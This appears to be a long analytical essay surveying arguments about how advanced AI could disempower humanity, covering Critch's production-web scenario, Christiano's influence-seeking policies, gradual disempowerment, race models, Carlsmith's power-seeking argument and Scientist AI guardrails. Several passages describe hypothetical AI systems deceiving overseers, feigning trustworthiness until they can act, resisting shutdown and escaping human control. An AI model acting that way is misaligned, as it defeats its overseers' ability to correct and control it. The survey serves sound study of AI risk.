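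1. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to sell "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work.
2. The software spreads to almost every industry. Companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind, which increases the pressure on everyone else to automate.
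3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, with very generous retirement packages.
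4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts offer no remedy, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting a very good deal.
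6. People finally agree that the companies are working against human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. Production uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details and keeps the ending.

| Version | Who automates first | What happens to banks and governments |
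|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | Companies abandon the banks, and regulators lose track |
| 1b | Engineers, with management following | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers | Banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their own rules or lose importance |
| 1d | Software organisations that broker deals for a new digital currency | Free houses and gifts discourage opposition, and governments respond slowly |

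In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find they can't without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In version 1d, factories are building more factories after little more than a year. Each one produces five more a day until its resources run out. If no factory ran out of resources, one would become about 60 million in ten days.

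### Why removing one company changes little

Critch calls what these versions share a robust *agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It makes no difference whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or whether banks automate or go out of business, as long as faster methods keep displacing slower ones.

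Suppose the board of one construction company decides to keep its human managers. The company negotiates more slowly and loses contracts to automated competitors, which put up the buildings instead. If a regulator closes the most aggressive company, its customers move to the next one. Either way, the same work goes to companies under the same pressure. Critch points out that in the restaurant example, it can be easier to talk the entire group out of going than to persuade one person to stay behind.

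Critch also describes a war that fits the pattern. Two countries build systems to detect attacks and promise total retaliation, and one system malfunctions. Everyone dies, whether the retaliation is automatic or officials receive the false alarm and follow their public instructions. Better detectors would make this less likely, but he thinks deterring threats with threats is also an essential part of the cause.

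Critch doesn't want to call such processes agents, and he doesn't think they are all bad, since competition to regulate AI well could protect people in the same robust way. He also doesn't think his description replaces the usual one. If humanity were destroyed, we could say that many agents did it, each playing a significant part, or that competition gradually pushed humans out. Critch compares these to describing the human body in terms of chemistry or biology. The agent description suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, the competition description suggests reducing the pressure to compete, and he thinks both measures are probably necessary.

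A later reviewer recommended the post to everyone they mentored but was unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The reviewer expected that more detailed scenarios could address most of these objections. Another reviewer accepted that problems without agency exist, but called the post a distraction from the larger problems, which involve agency.

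### Would an aligned company turn on its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments. Alignment here means that an AI system does what the people it works for want. Christiano accepted that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal, but argued that it doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. A company run by aligned AI could join the production web, grow as fast as the others and still pay its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies do to secure electricity. So he asked Critch where such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

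In Critch's answer, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead, and the company drifts away from its owners' wishes because it follows their instructions. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may prevent an agreement.

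Critch regards alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating "very nearly aligned" as "aligned". He points out that 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But that calculation applies only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them, and the two men disagree about whether that is the case.

Christiano replied that the chief executive in this answer is plainly misaligned. A system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins. By his estimate, someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional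 to saving, the loss is closer to a third.)

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world total of about $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of these countries that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident, and put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

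A third participant proposed a case in which two countries' loyal AI systems sincerely advise their leaders to commit to automatic retaliation, because the systems are worse at bargaining than anyone realises. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over an irreversible decision to systems so bad at forecasting its results.

Christiano has the stronger argument about extinction. In Critch's own story, the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business practices in the early years, which means the AI is misaligned. But Critch does explain why owners would put such systems in charge. Shulman agreed that competition is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. The practical disagreement is about whether the AI or the competition is easier to fix.

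### Measurable goals and influence-seeking

Christiano had already described two ways that AI could lead to disaster without a sudden takeover by one malicious machine. The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019) applies Goodhart's law to a whole society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work, but trial and error won't show them how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants, because there is no quick test of success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it gives the biggest advantage to goals that are easy to measure over short periods.

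The police, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints. Companies can increase their profits by making better products or by manipulating customers and regulators. At first people notice these failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and fixing the measures is also left to trial and error, guided by another measurable goal. Some states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while.

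The second part is about patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt officials and companies obsessed with growth. Unless something suppresses them, these patterns come to dominate large systems simply because they spread. Training a model means searching through many policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeping those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because it would do good work to make people rely on it.

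Christiano doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many more goals would lead a system to seek influence than would match the intended goal. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If influence-seeking policies do appear, giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy rewards those policies for seeming trustworthy. The same selection could happen inside one computer during training, or across an economy as engineers try out designs for automated companies.

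He expects influence-seeking systems to behave well until people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures. The breakdown might also happen quietly, with a general giving an order that nobody carries out.

Only the first part of the essay clearly describes optimisation without agency. The influence-seekers in the second part are agents, since they understand the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. The second part uses market-like selection to explain where these dangerous agents would come from. Anyone who thinks agency is the real danger can accept most of it.

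### When institutions no longer need people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process they called *gradual disempowerment*, which could happen without any AI system seeking power or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argue that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and enough public consent to govern. A government that neglects its population badly enough loses revenue and may lose power. If AI can do the work, the government can neglect people with much less risk to its revenue and power.

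*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may learn to exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient state run by AI has little need for democratic participation. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since people with less money have less political influence, and a culture shaped by AI may lead them to see handing over power as a good thing.

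*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such a state to a *rentier state*, which earns most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from its citizens' work. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government. They are better examples of the outcome that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction. Because the loss must be permanent, depending on AI isn't enough to count as disempowerment. People often delegate decisions but keep the power to change the rules or take authority back.

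The process could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive, but their work reflects different values from those of their human members, important work could drift away from human values while humans still do some of it.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that the convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. Consumers with money still decide which cultural products sell. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to keep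 control. Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if technical alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit answered that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, so people who live on investments depend more on the state. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what they are or how to spend them. If government AI is loyal to the institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, and if it is loyal to the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship.

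The example of the king also supports the opposing view. One commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through open conflict, not quietly and gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. On this reading, people with formal power fight before they give it up.

Davidson's reply mainly narrows the claim. It makes the disempowerment of everyone look unlikely if AI is aligned, because a small group with money, authority and honest advice should be able to protect itself. But Davidson agrees that states may lose their reason to look after ordinary citizens, and that power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. Someone who owns no capital and can't find work would lose influence in either account. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than both in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He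 expects humanity to be disempowered by default even if developers align AI to its users, because people would keep choosing to give it more power.

### Whether incentives settle the outcome

All of these stories assume that economic pressure mostly prevails. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but none that slows it. People resent being pushed around, and they form movements, go on strike and elect different governments. They also respond to what they expect AI to do, and this can change the outcome, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. These reactions might cause serious social conflict before the most advanced AI exists. The criticism applies less well to earlier stories, since Christiano includes badly directed popular campaigns for reform and Critch includes a government that avoids shutting down the web for fear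 of civil war. Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is unlikely but does not show that the opposition would win.

Beard has a related doubt about incentives. In the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, a commenter argued that AI researchers won't get to choose what kind of AI the world builds, because someone will always profit from an AI that can run a company. Beard replied that such incentives are only part of the explanation. Standard economics makes strong assumptions about how companies and people behave. Even selfish people can care stubbornly about status and reputation, most people have some concern for others, and companies couldn't function if their employees cooperated only for money. Beard doesn't conclude that the situation is safer, because loyalty to a group can also be very dangerous. Beard's best guess is that things will turn out weirder than anyone expects.

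This objection is strong while companies consist of people, because an employee who cares about their reputation can refuse to do something profitable and harmful. But companies lose their employees in stage three of Critch's story, and Flint's argument begins with the same change. Whether an automated company would keep anything like human scruples depends on how developers train its AI, so the answer again depends partly on alignment.

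### Changing incentives, rules and pace

If the danger comes from competition, making one company's AI safer will not be enough. Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find ways for companies and countries to make agreements they can trust. He admits that nobody has worked out what "tolerable" means in any industry. He also recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, whose routines and checks keep hazardous operations safe regardless of who is on duty.

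In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) mathematically model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Whatever a firm spends on speed it can't spend on safety, according to UChicago Harris, the policy school where two of the three economists work. In the model, firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

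To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 400. The expected value for the builder is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 400 = −40, so a firm on its own would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −80. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.8 × 25 − 80 = −60. Joining is the better choice, although both firms would prefer that nobody raced. If each firm were sure that the other would stay out, neither would start.

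This is why a *commitment device*, which penalises breaking a promise or makes it impossible, can help. The economists find that mergers, limits on resources and a cautious publicly run competitor can also help in some circumstances. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, considers competition policy critical and also wants changes to political institutions. These proposals may conflict. Having fewer firms might reduce racing but would also concentrate power, which Davidson fears, while breaking up large firms could intensify the race.

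Proposals to protect people's incomes run into a similar difficulty. *Position* recommends that governments tax AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But a government that relies on this tax gets its revenue from AI, which is how, according to the paper, governments lose that reason. Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision each year, though they would still rely on the government to protect their property.

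Researchers also disagree about when to act. Davidson would leave much of the work until the problems appear, because people will then understand them better and have AI to help. That is sensible if people still have enough power by then to change course. Critch's story is a warning that they may not, since everyone in it sees the problem before the end but cannot stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds no single agent or event to guard against in a gradual loss of control. It suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met.

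Flint's argument suggests a need for some way to choose a pace of deployment other than the one the market produces. But slowing the race doesn't always make it safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm fewer resources always delays the expected arrival of AGI, but its effect on the chance of a catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

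## The view that agency is what makes advanced AI dangerous

Writers who locate the danger in agency think a capable AI system could, like a person, study a regulator, guess what the regulator will do next and wait for a better moment to act. Competition can also undo a regulator's work, as it does in Critch's story, but it involves no such planning. These writers therefore think such a system would be much harder to stop than a market or a faulty machine.

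Natural selection and market competition work best when each small step already helps, but a planner can take several steps that are useless or harmful in themselves because it has a model of where they lead. Suppose a combination lock has five dials with ten digits each. If each dial clicks at the right digit, trial and error opens the lock in at most 50 tries. If nothing clicks, there are 100,000 combinations to try. But someone who reasons that the owner probably wrote the combination down, and searches the desk, may open the lock on the first try.

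*Agents are dangerous*, an introduction to the mathematical study of agents, similarly argues that an agent with a general ability to search for plans can aim for anything its model of the world can represent. If that model comes to include the agent's overseers or its own design, the agent can start looking for ways to change them.

Undirected optimisation can also get around new obstacles. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs that none of their ancestors encountered, and stick insects deceive birds. But selection needed many generations to produce these results, and most variants failed. A stick insect can't change its disguise when a particular bird sees through it. A capable agent could adapt a deception to whoever was watching, and could behave well for years if it expected a better opportunity later.

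### Ngo's six traits

This argument describes what a capable agent could do but doesn't show that anyone will build one. In 2020 Richard Ngo tried to define more exactly what such an agent would need by dividing agency into six traits, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
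- *Consequentialism*: it compares plans by how good their outcomes would be.
- *Scale*: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choices.
- *Coherence*: its parts all work towards the plan it has chosen.
- *Flexibility*: it revises its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation app is slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. Most animals have some self-awareness and coherence. Ngo thinks a group could also have these traits, though it would probably be less coherent if its members had learned by competing with each other.

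Ngo distinguishes an agent's goals from the objective it was selected for. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, but no insect is trying to sustain a society. Suppose developers reward an AI system for solving mathematical problems. It might learn the goal of solving them by thinking, or of solving them by any available means, including taking over other people's computers. If it never had a chance to seize resources during training, Ngo sees no reason to assume that it learned the second goal. He compares this to wanting a coffee, where ordering ten would make it slightly more certain that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone is trying to maximise that certainty.

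Ngo also gives two reasons to worry. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come, so goals can grow well beyond the setting that produced them. And developers will want AI that can run a company, which requires weighing consequences over years.

He argues that agency doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and that training has to select for it. Scientific research might be easier for a machine to learn than desires, since tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. But training in open-ended environments rewards systems that think ahead, especially if they have rivals. Since 2020, developers have moved in this direction by training models on long tasks with checkable answers. This directly rewards planning and flexibility, but gives much less reason to expect a system to care about the distant future.

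### Carlsmith's argument in six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the concern about agency into an argument whose parts people can dispute separately. It concerns AI systems that meet three conditions:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
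- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A chess program plans, but it has no model of power outside the game. A political scientist's statistical model may represent power well, but it has no plans. Carlsmith's argument requires all three conditions, and says that by 2070:

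1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
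6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps were true, then multiplied the results. The total was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. Small changes at each of the six steps can double the total. If all six had the same probability, raising it from about 61% to about 68% would raise the total from 5% to 10%.

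The later steps rely on instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for earlier. Carlsmith adds that losing control of such a system would differ from ordinary industrial accidents because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it has no goal of spreading and no awareness of efforts to contain it.

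Some writers support the same worry by pointing out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

The argument doesn't require a perfect expected utility maximiser, a sudden jump in capabilities or a single system that takes over the world. It is also compatible with the market account, since competition helps explain why people would deploy unsafe systems at step 2, and many systems together may cause the damage at steps 4 and 5. Step 3 is much more disputed, because it depends on what goals training produces and how well developers can check them.

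### Wanting as a kind of behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed measuring optimisation power in bits, and Nate Soares go further than Ngo and Carlsmith. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training AI to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make it want things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that such an AI "will behave as though it wants things", whether or not it has human-style desires or feelings. By this they mean that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

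*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the supplement, uses Deep Blue as an example. The program took no pleasure in chess and had no urge to prove itself. A human player who lost those motives would probably play much worse, but Deep Blue didn't need them because it found winning moves by a different method.

This definition is close to Flint's account of an optimising system. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a strong optimiser is therefore also an agent, because any system that can steer the real world towards difficult outcomes despite obstacles wants something in the sense that matters to them.

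Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that long tasks require persistence, because surprises keep arising and a system that chose a new target after each one would rarely finish anything. Soares illustrates this persistence with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk as if it had a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

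His second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans acquired a mixture of other wants and later invented birth control. An AI system might likewise acquire goals that merely went along with success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be an obstacle to those goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines this fear of alien motives and concludes that it has real force, but is less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

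Paul Christiano objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. Suppose a model is very good at saying which action would get the most of X, and adapts its advice when something goes wrong. It will give equally good advice about Y if someone asks about that instead. People can therefore control what the model "wants" by changing the prompt, but the argument for danger depends on a want that they can't change or test for. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans well but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board.

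One reply was that it matters where the observer draws the boundary of the system. The model may have no goal, but a larger system that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards X could still pursue X persistently. This describes the loop in Veedrac's story well, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano. A blender that fetched its own apples but stopped whenever its owner pressed the switch would meet Soares's definition and still be fairly safe. Finishing long tasks shows that a system can keep pursuing a target while it works, but not that it would resist someone who tried to change the target.

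Some readers reject the definition itself. The book describes what looks like strong wanting as "a property of moves that win", not of a mind. A blog review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review, part 2*, calls this backwards because people see a win and then read intention into it, though the machine may have been lucky. But luck is a poor explanation for a system that wins from many positions against many opponents. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

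The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that the book hardly defends its assumption that nobody will soon be able to build superhuman AI without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If someone could build a superhuman system that only answered questions honestly, much of the book's case would not apply to it.

### Why tools become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver to decide. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and reports the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out that last step, since they can usually separate it from the calculation.

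In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons why tools won't remain tools. One is that agents are more profitable, partly because people are slow. The delay from keeping a person in the loop matters more as the AI improves. Suppose a trading program and the person who approves its decisions each take one second. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If engineers cut the program's time to a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast.

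People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In advanced chess, where human players may consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. Around 2007, as the programs improved, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

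The other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. A system that studied a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably not see a single successful grip, so it would learn little about gripping. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

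Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool when actions don't help and beat it when they do. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is about performance, so it gives no reason to think the agent will be as safe as the tool.

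The economic argument has largely proved correct. According to a comment on *AGI isn't just a technology*, developers gained access to OpenAI's language model in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. By 2025 the largest companies were promoting agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its annual developer conference to agents, and Google announced ones that could learn a task from a single demonstration. By 2026 many agents ran their code without anyone reading it first, so the human decision that Karnofsky relied on was often missing.

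The argument about learning has also held up fairly well, now that developers use reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. But Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. The essay's examples of useful actions include choosing which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing, and neither gives a system goals in the outside world. The products of 2025 and 2026 show that companies will give AI systems more freedom to act when it is profitable. They are much weaker evidence that the systems will have goals of their own that outlast a customer's task.

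### Why a market may be a weak optimiser

People who worry about agents often hear that markets and companies are already dangerous superhuman systems. *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* argues that markets are superintelligent because people produce far more goods and services with them than without them.

One critic imagines a market of 15 housecats that live behind walls and trade by dropping objects and treats down a chute. Each cat has about 10 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, so together they have about as many as one human. They could specialise and gain from trade, but they could not learn abstract mathematics together, because offers and treats carry far too little information. Prices between people are similarly limited. Buyers can infer from a rise in the price of copper that it has become scarcer, but not why. This limit also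 makes prices useful, because millions of people can adjust to them without understanding one another's circumstances. The example shows that markets are bad at thinking that has to happen in one place, not that they are weak at everything.

Companies have managers and plans, so they are closer to agents, but they combine their employees' intelligence better on some tasks than on others. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because the work divides into parts. If a company as large as Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it would have played about as well as its best employee. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

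In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles uses a simple model to show how slowly a team's best idea improves as the team grows. Each member suggests one idea, and the team picks the best. Idea quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| People who suggest an idea | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
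| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

Miles gets lower figures from his simulation, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, but the diminishing returns are the same. The model also overstates how well real companies do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In AlphaGo's match against Lee, expert commentators mistook one of its most important moves for an error. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

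Companies also rarely follow a single plan to the end. Arbital points out that executives may give up profits to avoid personal legal trouble, and that almost no one at a company would die to advance its interests. Even *The UFAI among us*, which likens companies to unfriendly AI, acknowledges that companies are bad at passing information up the hierarchy.

People can usually see what a company is doing in time to respond. Miles compares corporate thinking to sending a hard disk by post, which delivers a lot of data but takes days. A company can do an enormous amount of work but reacts no faster than the people in it, so even governments can sometimes keep up. A software agent might do as much work and react much faster than any person.

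This is a good case against treating today's companies as a preview of superhuman AI. It is much weaker against Flint and Critch, who write about companies that no longer need people. Miles sets aside companies that use AI to keep the comparison simple, and Carlsmith notes that a fully non-human corporation would escape the limits that human abilities and values place on existing ones. A company staffed by superhuman AIs would also have most of the advantages that Arbital attributes to such an AI, including speed, perfect copies and the ability to improve its own algorithms. The comparison does suggest that competition alone doesn't make the production web lethal, since markets have existed for thousands of years and Critch's story changes who or what does the work.

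### Scientist AI

If agency is the main danger, one response is to build AI without it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the actions available to a system. A person who is conscious but completely paralysed and unable to communicate has intelligence and goals but no affordances. Developers can make an AI system less dangerous by restricting any of the three, for instance by limiting its knowledge to one field or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Cutting off its actions is difficult because a system that can only talk to its operators may still influence them.

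Bengio and colleagues propose building an intelligent AI that has no goals. Their *Scientist AI* is still a research plan. It would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so extra computing power should make it more accurate rather than better at pursuing an aim of its own.

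A system that only makes predictions might still influence events. For example, a forecast that one candidate will win an election can affect the vote. To avoid this, operators could ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist. Its training would also not depend on how its answers affected the real world, so it would never learn to steer events to make its predictions come true.

Besides helping scientists, the system could act as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent proposes to change the settings of a power station, and the operators accept at most a one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm from any action. If the Scientist AI estimates the chance at one in 500, the guardrail blocks the change without having to determine whether the agent meant any harm.

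Veedrac's story raises the objection that very good answers can be dangerous. Someone could ask a Scientist AI how to build a new weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to achieve a goal, doing it and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. *Tools want to become agents* adds that for almost any goal, a tool's best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", or something more complicated that has the same effect.

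Bengio and colleagues reply that their design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, and that misuse needs other measures. A second copy of the system could estimate the harm an answer might cause and withhold dangerous answers. Security could stop people from stealing or modifying the system, and laws could forbid them from turning it into an unguarded agent. These measures are a reasonable response to requests for weapons, where the harm is easy to foresee. They work less well when the harm comes later and through other people, as with the better computers in Veedrac's last case. A guardrail strict enough to block such answers would also block much useful science.

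If Gwern is right, companies may also prefer agents. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only real solution to the race, and hope countries will agree to it more readily if they can get many of the benefits of AI without agents. The guardrail may be easier to sell than the Scientist AI alone, because customers could keep their agents. An automated check would also avoid much of the delay that makes human approval expensive, although a company would still lose money whenever the guardrail blocked a profitable action.

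## The view that AI systems are neither optimisers nor agents by default

Bengio and colleagues think developers would have to deliberately design an AI to have no goals. Other writers think developers already get something close to such an AI unless they set out to build an agent. This view has four main versions, none of which concludes that AI is safe. Eric Drexler argues that training doesn't select for survival, so there is no reason to expect AI to acquire an animal's drives. The simulator account treats a language model as a system that imitates characters, some of whom have goals. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and their co-authors class language models with markets and libraries. SJ Beard doubts that the world divides neatly into agents and everything else.

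### Drexler on selection and drives

Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revision of his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, starts from the principle that a selection process shapes what it produces. Every ability animals have, including intelligence, exists because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce or came along with something that did. Drexler thinks people expect an intelligent machine to protect itself and compete for resources because every intelligence they know of evolved this way.

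Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a task, and researchers keep the designs and training methods that yield useful systems. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. A translation model that would resist deletion, for example, scores no better at translating than one that wouldn't.

The two processes also pass on information differently. The training procedure uses a network's wrong answers to adjust its weights, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations. One research team can also copy another's published method immediately, but birds can't pass the design of their wings to bats. Often there isn't a single system that could survive or die. A product may call on dozens of models for a few moments each, and a fleet of robots can pool what they learn in one set of weights, which remain usable if a robot is lost.

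Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as if they want things. Models trained on human writing learn how people who value power and survival think, and can reproduce that thinking when the context prompts it. But he expects habits acquired this way to vary with the context and to be fairly easy to change. A drive that organised the whole system, as the drive to survive does in animals, would be much harder to remove.

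He also accepts instrumental convergence, but only for systems that act on final goals, a condition he thinks many writers forget. A system that can only reason about such goals, or that works on a task when asked and then stops, doesn't meet it.

Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dairy cows give far more milk than their wild ancestors did and depend on people to look after them. The comparison only partly supports his view, because cows still have the drives of their wild ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, but as Drexler points out, it does learn from the writing of humans, who evolved.

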